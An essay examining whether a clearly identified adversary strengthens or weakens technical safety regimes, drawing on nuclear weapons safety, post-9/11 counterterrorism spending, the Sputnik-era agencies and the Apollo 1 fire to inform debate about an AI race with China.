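# Does a clearly identified adversary help or hinder technical safety regimes?

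## Safety regimes, adversaries and how to compare them

A technical safety regime is the set of devices, standards, agencies and research programmes that keeps a dangerous technology from causing unintended harm. Civil aviation has one, which includes airworthiness rules, crash investigators and flight recorders. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories have them too, and governments and companies are now building one for artificial intelligence (AI). Some regimes developed while facing a focal adversary, meaning a named actor, such as a state or a terrorist group, on whom public and official concern about a danger centres. The people who built and guarded American nuclear weapons were concerned with the Soviet Union, whereas airline engineers had no such enemy and spent most of their effort on metal fatigue, weather and human error.

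Whether an adversary helps or hinders technical safety regimes has become a practical question for AI, because many American politicians and executives describe the technology as a contest with China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace this description from a 2024 congressional commission's call for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. They fear a race to the bottom on safety. An adversary can also bring money and attention, and the main evidence on which effect is larger comes from the history of other dangerous technologies.

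### Safety and security

Safety, in the strict sense, is protection against accidents, errors and malfunctions that nobody intends, while security is protection against people who try to steal, misuse or break something. A nuclear weapon needs both. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, it must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise, which engineers call the always/never problem.

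If a bomber crashes with a nuclear bomb aboard, burning jet fuel can turn the bomb's plutonium core into airborne particles. Some warheads therefore have a fire-resistant pit, a continuous barrier around the core that holds the molten plutonium long enough for firefighters to put out the fire. The warhead's chance of a premature nuclear detonation in such an accident must not exceed one in a million. These measures would not stop a thief, so the department also relies on guards, sensors and a rule that at least two vetted people be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. It tests its defences with mock attacks. Many weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use.

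Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, draws the same distinction in his history of these locks. His evidence is the "unique signal" that a modern US weapon must receive before it can arm, a pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The signal is usually unclassified, because secrecy would not make an accident any less likely to produce it, whereas a PAL code would be useless once it became public.

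Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between accidental and deliberate harm with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to see whether the two match. If static corrupts the message, they will almost always differ. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum, and the receiver will notice nothing. To stop the eavesdropper, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues want AI researchers to sort problems by intent in the same way. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of its own limitations has a safety problem, and one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem.

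Usage in the field is looser than that. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as Lin and colleagues note, counts malicious use under "safety". The two also overlap in practice, since a hacker who hijacks a driverless car may well crash it. A government can therefore announce more money for "AI safety" and spend all of it on keeping out hackers, and no one could tell from the label alone.

### Rival, attacker, shared enemy

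An adversary can play three roles, and people who speak of "the threat" from another country often conflate them. Suppose an AI laboratory finds a fault in its newest model that would take a month to repair.

If the adversary is a rival in a race, a developer that spends a month repairing a fault in its model loses a month of its lead, so it has an incentive to release the model with the fault. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a formal model of this incentive, in which two competing economies each care about their capability relative to the other's, and both do less alignment work (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) than would be best for the world.

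If a laboratory treats the adversary as an attacker to keep out, it has to ask whether an outsider could exploit a given fault. A fault that lets a spy copy the model takes priority over one that only makes the model err on its own, which may have to wait. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, gives a fair idea of the main priorities under this approach, which include staff vetting, technical security standards, and classified threat intelligence that governments would share with laboratories. The agenda also covers AI agents that become threats themselves, so work that starts with spies can also address some problems unrelated to them.

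A shared enemy is one that competitors all fear, which gives a laboratory that finds a fault a reason to tell its competitors. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) surveys the economic and other literature behind the idea that a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature, increases cooperation. At the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would, according to SPSP's *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*. Terrorists seeking nuclear material have since provided a real example. The United States and Russia worked together for over two decades to guard and account for such material, according to the Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

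A country can be both a competitor and a security threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a speech that Vice President Vance gave in Paris in February 2025. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and also that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. The first warning is a reason to have fewer rules and the second is a reason to tighten security, so a laboratory that acted on both might well become harder to steal from but more prone to accidents.

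### Two hypotheses

The hopeful hypothesis is that having an enemy brings money, urgency and testing. The best-developed related theory is "creative insecurity", from the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. New technology creates winners and losers, and the losers resist it. Taylor argues that a country overcomes this resistance when external threats outweigh quarrels at home, because a threatened country must either earn the money for strategic imports or learn to make the goods itself. His *IGL2018 Dinner keynote* (2018) included a chart covering 1975 to 1995 in which countries under greater external threat had higher rates of innovation. The familiar American example is the spending that followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

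Taylor's evidence is about innovation, though, and a country can innovate a great deal in missiles while neglecting the safety of its missile crews. The evidence is also a correlation across countries, so it shows at most that the first link in the chain, from threat to technical effort, is plausible. Testing is a separate and probably more direct benefit of having an adversary, who looks for weaknesses that the designers missed and keeps looking after they have stopped.

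One hypothesis is that an enemy hinders safety by rewarding speed, diverting effort to security and closing off information. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made much of this case to the American military in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The military seeks technological superiority to deter attacks, but Danzig objects that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Fear of retaliation does not stop a pathogen from leaking or software from misbehaving. Rivals also soon copy new technology, often with lower safety standards, which creates more possible accidents. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for malice to preparing for accidents.

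Abiri adds a political mechanism, in which companies and officials use the contest to argue for removing oversight. He calls the view behind this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation actually slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country more secure on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. This is evidence against a lasting lead in AI, but it would be less relevant to a technology that spreads slowly.

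A government may keep safety flaws secret even without a political motive. A detailed description of a flaw is useful to both an enemy and an engineer at another site, and a government that fears the enemy enough will withhold it from both.

Both hypotheses could be right about different flaws. If an enemy improves safety work in general, engineers under threat should fix all kinds of flaws faster, including those an enemy couldn't exploit. If an enemy mainly redirects the work, engineers should quickly fix the flaws attackers can exploit but take as long as before, or longer, to fix those that cause accidents. The order of repairs can distinguish these two patterns, but total spending cannot.

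### Why the comparison is hard

Rivalry often creates the hazard as well as the response to it. In 1961 a B-52 carrying two large warheads crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of them came very close to detonating, according to Bellovin's Columbia University history. Anyone who credits the Soviet threat for the safety devices on board should also give it some of the blame for the bomber being loaded. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear launch, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Even if engineers then invented safeguards for automated launch, the world might have been better off not needing them.

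Accidents and hostility also rise together, because tension puts more weapons on alert and weapons on alert have more accidents. A reform that soon follows could be a response to either the adversary or the accidents. Sometimes there is a third possible cause, such as faster computers. Bellovin describes how three-dimensional models of bomb components, run on faster computers, showed that the older two-dimensional ones had been dangerously misleading, and that an accidental explosion was more likely than designers had thought to scatter radioactive material or even cause a nuclear yield.

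Uneven records also bias the comparison. An agency that lasts for sixty years has archives, official historians and retired staff who write memoirs, while a safety office that lost its budget after three years may leave a few memos. A historian who studies the survivors will conclude that threats produce strong institutions, because the weak ones left so little to study. Secrecy adds to the bias, since a regime that hides its accidents looks safer than one that publishes them.

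Even when one field clearly has an adversary and another doesn't, the two differ in other ways. Unlike nuclear weapons, airlines operate every day, which gives them a steady supply of small failures to learn from, and they have passengers who can choose not to fly. Comparing the same field before and after an adversary appears or fades avoids part of this problem, though other things also change over time.

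### What to compare

The time between discovering a flaw and fixing it is probably the most telling measure, because the flaw stays the same and only the motive to repair it varies. This measure requires a dated record of when somebody first knew of the flaw. The next most telling measure is how the money was spent, since a large budget may have paid for guards and fences, or for faster rockets.

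Accident counts are a less objective measure of safety than they appear when the worst accident is very rare. Suppose the standard is one nuclear detonation in a million accidents, but the true chance is one in a thousand. If thirty weapons went through crashes and fires, there would still be about a 97 percent chance (0.999^30) that none produced a nuclear explosion. A clean record over thirty accidents is therefore weak evidence that the designers met the standard. Assessments of rare catastrophes have to rely mostly on near misses and engineering tests.

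Two further outcomes to compare are openness, because engineers elsewhere can learn only from failures they can read about, and whether a regime survives once the threat fades or the politics change. About ten years ago, China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official cooperation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, so the building and the personal contacts have so far outlasted the agreement between governments.

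The adversary's part differs a good deal from field to field, and every field has dangers that need no adversary.

| Field | Adversary | Role | Danger with no adversary acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Soviet Union; thieves, disloyal insiders and terrorists | Rival, attacker, at times shared enemy | Fires, crashes, lightning |
| US agencies founded after Sputnik | Soviet Union | Rival | Rocket and spacecraft failures |
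| Biological laboratories | Foreign weapons programmes; bioterrorists | Rival, attacker | Infections and leaks |
| Computer security | Criminals and state hackers | Attacker | Software errors |
| Civil aviation, nuclear power, the ozone layer | None for most of the safety work | None | Crashes, reactor accidents, damage from industrial chemicals |
| AI | China, as seen from the United States; thieves and misusers of models | Rival, attacker, possibly shared enemy | Systems that act against their developers' intentions |

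### Nuclear history as a guide to AI

Researchers looking for precedents for AI use the first row of that table more than any other, at least when the subject is catastrophe or international security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The works fall into four groups, covering the early years of a transformative technology, international strategy, treaties and international bodies, and domestic safety regulation.

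Hatz's main finding is that most of these uses do not depend on AI being much like a bomb. Some authors borrow concepts, such as turning "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the proposal that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers should not put off safety research until just before they reach powerful AI, since their ideas will leak and competitors will be close behind. Some also use the 1940s to make bold ideas respectable, arguing that if serious people once proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority, a similar proposal for AI chips is at least fit for discussion.

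AI still differs greatly from nuclear weapons. It is a general-purpose technology, mostly software, that private companies are developing quickly, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Hatz replies that a difference can be instructive because it shows which nuclear policies would fail if copied. This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to causal claims, such as the claim that an adversary improves safety. Hatz cites two warnings that apply directly here. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts to bring the bomb under international control, add that there is only one such case and that the record of it may be biased.

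Optimism also varies across the 43 works. Hatz finds the works on domestic regulation "quite optimistic". These draw mainly on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, where regulators faced no national enemy. The works on strategy and treaties, which rely on the Cold War, report many more obstacles. The reason may only be that a government can regulate its own companies more easily than it can bargain with another power.

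McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that leaders of the great powers often equate progress in AI with arms racing, and that this reasoning intensifies the competition and risks less safe practices. He still finds the Cold War a useful comparison, mainly because the superpowers eventually learned to reduce risks reciprocally, with one side taking a small step and pressing the other to match it.

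## How a named enemy raises attention and money

The hopeful hypothesis assumes people will pay more to reduce a danger when an enemy is behind it. *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), provides a well-known test case. Terrorism and climate change could both bring catastrophe, but the United States responded aggressively to terrorism and did very little about climate change. The Iraq War alone cost the country more than the anticipated cost of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions.

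### From an attack to a budget

The process starts with a salient event. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem rose from less than 1 percent before September 2001 to 46 percent in October 2001.

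Leaders can also intensify concern about a threat by giving it a human face. Sunstein calls this the "Goldstein effect", after Emmanuel Goldstein, the state enemy in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose face appears on a screen every day for citizens to shout at. After the September 11 attacks, that face was Osama bin Laden's. Climate change comes from billions of people driving, heating their homes and eating, so leaders can't blame it on one person. A face is not enough by itself, though. The FBI added bin Laden to its list of ten most wanted fugitives in 1999, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies, but terrorism still hardly registered in Gallup's polls in 2001, before the attacks.

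A culprit gives people somebody to be angry with, and strong feeling encourages what Sunstein calls probability neglect. People then focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is, so they might pay as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as a one-in-ten-thousand risk. They can also greatly overestimate the odds. In survey results that Sunstein cites, people put their own risk from terrorism at 8.27 percent on average, or about one in twelve, whereas the September 11 attacks killed roughly one American in 100,000. A few very high answers may account for much of that average, but even a tenth of it would be a large overestimate.

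The final step is willingness to pay. Sunstein contrasts support for fighting terrorism with polls on the Kyoto Protocol, in which support fell once the question stated a monthly cost. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because American households never got a monthly bill for the Iraq War, which the government paid for largely by borrowing. The Kyoto polls may show only that people like a policy less when they see its price, and a poll that put a price on counterterrorism might have found the same.

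### Other differences between terrorism and climate change

Sunstein gives the main role to Americans' own rough cost-benefit analysis rather than to the enemy. In his view, they believed that aggressive steps against terrorism would soon make them safer at an acceptable cost. They also believed that aggressive steps on climate would do little for Americans in the near future, so they were not willing to pay much for them. Availability, outrage, probability neglect and myopia (giving too little weight to the distant future) influence this analysis. On this account, the Goldstein effect works by making the benefits of fighting terrorism look larger.

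Some of what Americans believed about the climate was reasonable. Greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone else, and much of it arrives decades later, whereas a stronger cockpit door protects passengers from its first flight. The hijackers also did their damage in a single morning, which was far more memorable than a slow rise in average temperature. Because speed, cost and the distribution of harm all favoured action on terrorism, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in spending was due to bin Laden.

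Sunstein expected Americans to support significant steps on climate change if the costs came to seem acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps including a salient incident, convinced them that they had much to gain fairly soon. Neither condition involves an enemy. The United States had already joined the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, an agreement with low costs and no named enemy. Even after a deliberate attack, funding may not depend on identifying the enemy. American spending on biological defence rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001, years before investigators settled on a culprit.

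### Experiments on culprits and enemies

Experiments can vary what people know about a culprit while keeping the harm the same, a method that comes from research on victims. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people are more generous towards a specific victim than towards "statistical" victims whom nobody has yet identified. This is hard to test because a name and a photograph also convey information, such as the victim's age, that may affect sympathy. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by specifying whether the victim had already been chosen without revealing anything about the person. In one study they asked people to donate to a charity that builds houses, telling some that the charity had already selected a family and others that it would select one later. Neither group learned which family, but people gave more when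 the charity had already chosen.

Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, then applied the idea to wrongdoers. Participants played a game in which each could contribute money to the group or keep it, and contributors could then pay to punish someone who had not contributed. They knew this person only by a number, which some drew before choosing a punishment and others drew afterwards. Those who had already drawn the number punished more harshly, although it told them nothing useful about the person. They also reported more anger, which statistically helped to explain the harsher punishment.

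This is good evidence that merely singling out a culprit can make people angrier, at least in a laboratory and for small sums. Later research has been less consistent. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for an experiment, cites four papers in which identification helped offenders and two in which it harmed them, with one paper in both groups. Perhaps knowing who an offender is can also arouse sympathy. The experiment would test whether the effect depends on the punisher being a victim or a bystander. If it does, the results might apply to a public that has just suffered an attack but not to one that has only heard warnings about a foreign rival.

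An angry public might also be satisfied by punishment, such as a trial or a war, and take little interest in protective measures such as better locks, and even less in better fire extinguishers.

*An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) tested the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that a powerful enemy can be easier to live with than a world in which misfortunes strike at random. In the first study, participants who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after being reminded of hazards they couldn't control. In the second, threatening participants' sense of control over such hazards strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. In the third, people were especially likely to credit an enemy with influence over events when society as a whole seemed disordered.

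Their fourth study raises a problem for the hopeful hypothesis. The researchers again threatened participants' sense of control, then had them consider an enemy whose power was unclear. Participants then saw less risk in the world around them and felt more in control of their lives. If this happens outside the laboratory, a government that names an enemy may get more support for defence against it while making people less worried about fires, leaks and faulty software. However, Sullivan and colleagues measured beliefs and feelings, so their results don't directly show an effect on budgets. Motro and Sullivan, in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, later proposed that anger at the enemy and anxiety about the threat jointly affect how much control people feel they have. Anger would then both drive people to punish a culprit and change how they feel about other dangers.

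### How long the money lasted

Public attention to terrorism faded and then returned with new attacks. By early November 2015, only 3 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. A month later, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 16 percent did.

Spending was much steadier. The Stimson Center's *Stimson Study Group on Counterterrorism Spending* counted homeland security, foreign programmes and the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Annual spending on this broad definition peaked at $260 billion in 2008, about sixteen times its 2001 level, and was still $175 billion in 2017, nearly eleven times the 2001 level. It stayed high perhaps partly because agencies and contractors defend a budget once they have it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a named enemy will bring in money for safety, since safety work often takes longer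 than a public scare lasts. But the money went to security, and accident prevention gained only where the two overlapped.

### Whether it went to the largest risks

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have spent years asking whether American counterterrorism measures were worth their cost. Their paper *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) uses four variables: the damage a successful attack would do, the likelihood of one, how much a measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. Suppose a measure costs $500 million a year and halves the risk of an attack that would do $5 billion in damage. It saves an average of $2.5 billion for each attack that would otherwise succeed, so it pays for itself only if there would be at least one such attack every five years without it.

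Homeland security spending as a whole does poorly on a cost-benefit test. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the increase in domestic spending over the decade after the September 11 attacks at more than $1 trillion. Even under assumptions that favoured the spending, the extra measures would have been cost-effective only if they stopped 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded, or more than four a day. Each attack would have had to be about as destructive as the 2010 Times Square car bomb might have been if it had exploded. Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of probability neglect for concentrating on worst cases.

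*Counter Terrorism Spending*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, does a similar calculation in lives. It values a life at $15 million, a generous figure. From 2002 through 2017 the country spent $978.5 billion on domestic counterterrorism, which would have had to save 65,233 lives to break even. That is over 4,000 a year, more than died on September 11. Terrorists murdered 172 people in those years. The calculation ignores damage to property and the economy, so it overstates how many lives the spending had to save, but counting that damage would probably not close so large a gap. Cato's figures are not wholly independent of Mueller's work, since he is a senior fellow there.

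Terrorism may have killed few people because the defences worked, but they would then have had to prevent more than 99 percent of the deaths while leaving few traces of the plots they stopped, which would be strange. Deterrence could explain some of the missing plots, because a would-be attacker who gives up at the planning stage leaves no record, but it would have to account for thousands of prevented deaths a year.

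Very large attacks are a more serious difficulty for Mueller and Stewart. If the attack in the example above did $5 trillion in damage, perhaps with a stolen nuclear weapon, the same measure would be worth its cost even if such an attack came only once in 5,000 years. Nobody can measure a rate that low from past attacks. A defender of the spending can therefore accept the arithmetic about car bombs and still support measures against nuclear terrorism. But this would justify guarding nuclear material, not the rest of the homeland security budget.

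An intelligent attacker also makes the likelihood of an attack harder to estimate. Terrorists, unlike floods, can look for weak points, and they may move to another target if they find one well guarded. A single protective measure may therefore be less useful than it appears, and analysts cannot simply project past frequencies forward.

Having a named enemy does not excuse doing without risk analysis. A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose findings appear in the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers*, found no methods at the Department of Homeland Security that were adequate to support its decisions on terrorism. The department did carry out serious analysis for natural hazards. The same department, in the same years, therefore gave less careful analysis to the danger with an enemy behind it. Terrorism is harder to model, which must be part of the reason. Another likely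 part is the fear of appearing complacent about terrorists, which has no real equivalent for floods.

Britain, Canada and Australia faced the same enemy and also increased their spending sharply after 2001. But Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) quotes Mueller and Stewart as finding that each spent proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States. Britain's internal threat may well have been greater than America's. Much of the difference is probably because the 2001 attacks happened on American soil, but the United States was also richer and had wider military commitments. Mueller and Stewart add that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism, so governments may have had more choice about how much to spend, and on what, than they believed at the time.

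## What the money after Sputnik paid for

The money that followed the September 11 attacks went mostly to security. An earlier surge of spending, on science and engineering, followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Within a year, the United States had two new research agencies and a large education law. None of the three had safety as its main purpose, but the space programme later provided an unusually clear test of whether money spent out of fear of a rival makes a technology safer.

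### Two agencies and a law

President Dwight Eisenhower did not think he faced an emergency. On October 9 he told reporters that Sputnik posed "no additional threat" to the country and that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". According to NASA's history of its own origins, his administration even saw an advantage in the launch. Donald Quarles, a defence official, said the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". The administration hoped to fly reconnaissance satellites one day and needed other countries to accept that satellites could cross borders freely. Sputnik had crossed borders without drawing any diplomatic protest.

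The public was much more worried. According to the Eisenhower Library, many Americans believed that a country able to launch a satellite could probably hit the United States with nuclear missiles. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets had "the ultimate weapon". One of Lyndon Johnson's aides said that Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, started planning an investigation on the night of the launch. Johnson saw an issue that mattered to the country and could help his party and his career. In November the Soviets launched a second satellite, with a dog aboard, and in December the first American attempt failed on live television.

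New institutions came quickly, starting with the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up in February 1958 to work on military uses of space. Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on July 29, and the agency opened on October 1. The White House built NASA around an existing aeronautics committee and added rocket engineers from defence programmes, according to the agency's commentary on the law.

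The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on September 2, is a good example of threat framing, or presenting a problem mainly as a danger posed by an adversary. The Senate had resisted federal aid to education for decades, according to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. After the launch, people who already wanted federal money for schools got the votes by promoting an education bill as a defence measure. A committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested the approach, and the sponsors renamed the bill, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center recounts. The law brought more than a billion dollars, according to the broadcaster WVIA (2007), and authorised 5,500 fellowships over four years, according to the text in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958).

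Funding for basic research also rose. The National Science Foundation, which funds university science, received $40 million in fiscal year 1958 and $134 million in 1959. NASA's budget grew far more. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) puts it at $744 million in 1961, or about 0.9 percent of federal spending, and $5.9 billion at its peak in 1966, or 4.4 percent. That was more than the government spent on transportation, welfare or education, according to Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014).

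### The missile gap

Much of the alarm arose because many people wrongly took Sputnik as proof that the Soviets already had a working force of intercontinental missiles. The idea of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Eisenhower had reason to doubt it, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large force. But the flights covered too little territory to settle the question, and because they were secret he could not use the photographs to answer his critics.

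Spy satellites showed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. Earlier forecasts had run into the hundreds.

By then President Kennedy had committed the country, in a speech on May 25, 1961, to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's budget grew about eightfold over the next five years, although officials knew for nearly all of that time that the missile gap did not exist. The Moon race was largely about prestige, and there the Soviet lead was real, since a Soviet cosmonaut had become the first person in orbit in April 1961. So correcting the mistake about missiles removed one reason for spending but left another in place. This might reassure anyone who hopes to raise money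 by pointing to an enemy, but it also means that the budget was a poor measure of the danger.

### How much was already planned

Shanahan (2014) argues in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, that Sputnik had no impact on the policies Eisenhower already had in place. In Shanahan's account, Eisenhower was following a strategy that went back to the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 and the CIA's reconnaissance work. Shanahan thinks historians are wrong to describe him, as they usually do, as a passive president reacting to a Soviet triumph.

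The dates support part of this. In February 1955 a panel of government advisers proposed launching a scientific satellite to establish the principle of "freedom of space", and Eisenhower approved a satellite that May, according to NASA's timeline. He also preferred uncrewed missions and did not want a race.

But "no impact" is too strong. Four days after the launch, Eisenhower asked for an army rocket to be prepared as a backup for reaching orbit, and it is hard to imagine Congress passing the 1958 education law without Sputnik. The thesis is most convincing about satellites and reconnaissance, where the threat sped up work already under way. It explains much less about Apollo, the programme to land astronauts on the Moon, which took most of the money and which Eisenhower had not planned. Without the rivalry, Apollo probably would not have existed on anything like that scale.

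### A fire at the peak of the budget

Apollo's money paid for rockets and spacecraft that could reach the Moon, but a fire on January 27, 1967, months after NASA's budget had peaked, showed that it had not made the spacecraft safe. Three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a launch inside a sealed command module on top of an unfuelled rocket. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The fire most likely started from an electrical arc near the floor, and it spread through nylon, foam and other combustible material. It burned for less than half a minute. The astronauts soon lost consciousness from toxic gases and died.

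The crew could not get out because the hatch opened inwards and the pressure of the fire held it shut. Even without that pressure, it took at least 90 seconds to remove. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open it. The first firefighters arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm, because nobody had classified the test as hazardous. The investigators found no evidence of sabotage, so this was purely a safety failure.

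The danger of oxygen fires was known before the accident. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) notes that other serious oxygen fires had occurred and that NASA had commissioned research on the subject, including a study it published in 1964. *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history on the Apollo Explorer website, describes more specific warnings. In September 1966, a General Electric executive, Hilliard Paige, warned the manager of the spacecraft programme about fires on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director for crewed flight complained that hazardous materials were harder to eliminate from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft.

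Published research on the hazard had been available to NASA for more than two years, but NASA did not fix it, even though this was the height of the race and the agency had more money than ever before. The Soviet Union could not have exploited the flaw. This is what one would expect if a rival redirects technical effort rather than improving safety in general, though a single accident cannot establish that.

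Some of the dangerous choices also had safety reasons. NASA had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space. Pure oxygen allowed a simpler and lighter system than a mixture of gases, and engineers who reviewed the question in 1965 thought it safer, as long as they kept flammable materials out of the cabin. They failed to seriously consider how those materials would burn in high-pressure oxygen on the launch pad.

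### Whether haste caused the fire

The investigators never named schedule pressure as a cause, but *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from the review board NASA appointed, records several things that look like haste. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the module without carrying out 113 significant engineering orders. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5:30 on the evening before the test, and four more pages the next morning. Managers also agreed orally to go ahead without completing or signing a required checklist. But the board concluded that the late revisions had not contributed to the accident. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) gave a broader explanation, that the team's devotion to the difficult problems of space travel had led it to neglect "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

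James Webb, NASA's administrator, gave better evidence in November 1967, when he told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule included some knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing combustible material. By Webb's own account, then, the deadline had left too little time for at least one important safety improvement.

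The manufacturer was also under pressure. According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA team under Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, had inspected the company in late 1965. The team found the spacecraft behind schedule and had "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments. The speed of the expansion may have been part of the trouble. By Kantor and Whalley's figures, NASA had about three contractor employees for each of its own in 1960 and eleven in 1965, so each NASA employee had far more outside work to supervise. After the fire, technicians who took the module apart found a wrench socket left inside.

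The Senate committee preferred another explanation. It concluded that NASA's success with pure oxygen throughout its two earlier crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, had led to "overconfidence and complacency". Engineers believed they had removed every source of ignition. People without a Moon deadline made similar mistakes. Within days of the Apollo fire, two airmen died in another pure-oxygen fire, in an Air Force test chamber in Texas.

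*Chariots for Apollo* also resists Eric Bergaust's charge, in *Murder on Pad 34*, that NASA had put speed before safety. It quotes Grissom, who said shortly before his death that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. This is a weak reply. Grissom also said he hoped an accident would not delay the programme, which suggests how much the schedule mattered even to the people at risk. Complacency probably explains why so few people saw the danger, and the deadline helps explain why warnings from those who did had so little effect.

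Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed flight of the new Soyuz spacecraft when its parachute lines tangled. Two fatal accidents so close together suggest that the race may have contributed, but new spacecraft are dangerous even without one.

### What changed, and why

NASA responded with strict new limits on combustible material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. Engineers also developed a hatch that opened quickly, protected the wiring and plumbing better, and provided a means of putting out fires. NASA began classifying every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and requiring rescue equipment at the pad. It set up an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the managers who ran the flights.

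The redesign raised NASA's estimate for the whole programme by only about 2 percent, from $22.7 billion to $23.2 billion, mostly because the work took longer. The first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968, which gave engineers time to catch up on the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket and the computers. Astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviets and within Kennedy's deadline. NASA evidently could have stopped to fix the cabin earlier and still met the deadline, though managers in 1966 did not know how much slack they had.

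Congress ordered NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review its plans and advise on hazards and safety standards. The agency already had a director of reliability and quality, but he worked inside the Apollo programme office. The panel was NASA's first independent safety review body, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*.

The accident is a more likely cause of these reforms than the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which existed both before and after it. NASA had raced the Soviet Union for more than eight years without creating an independent safety body, but it had two soon after the fire. In remarks attached to the committee's report, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were disturbed that serious shortcomings might never have come to light without a disaster. They also insisted that NASA should not treat 1969 as a fixed date. The full committee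 agreed that safety came before target dates, but it said that missing this one "would be regrettable" and defended the schedule as essential to good management.

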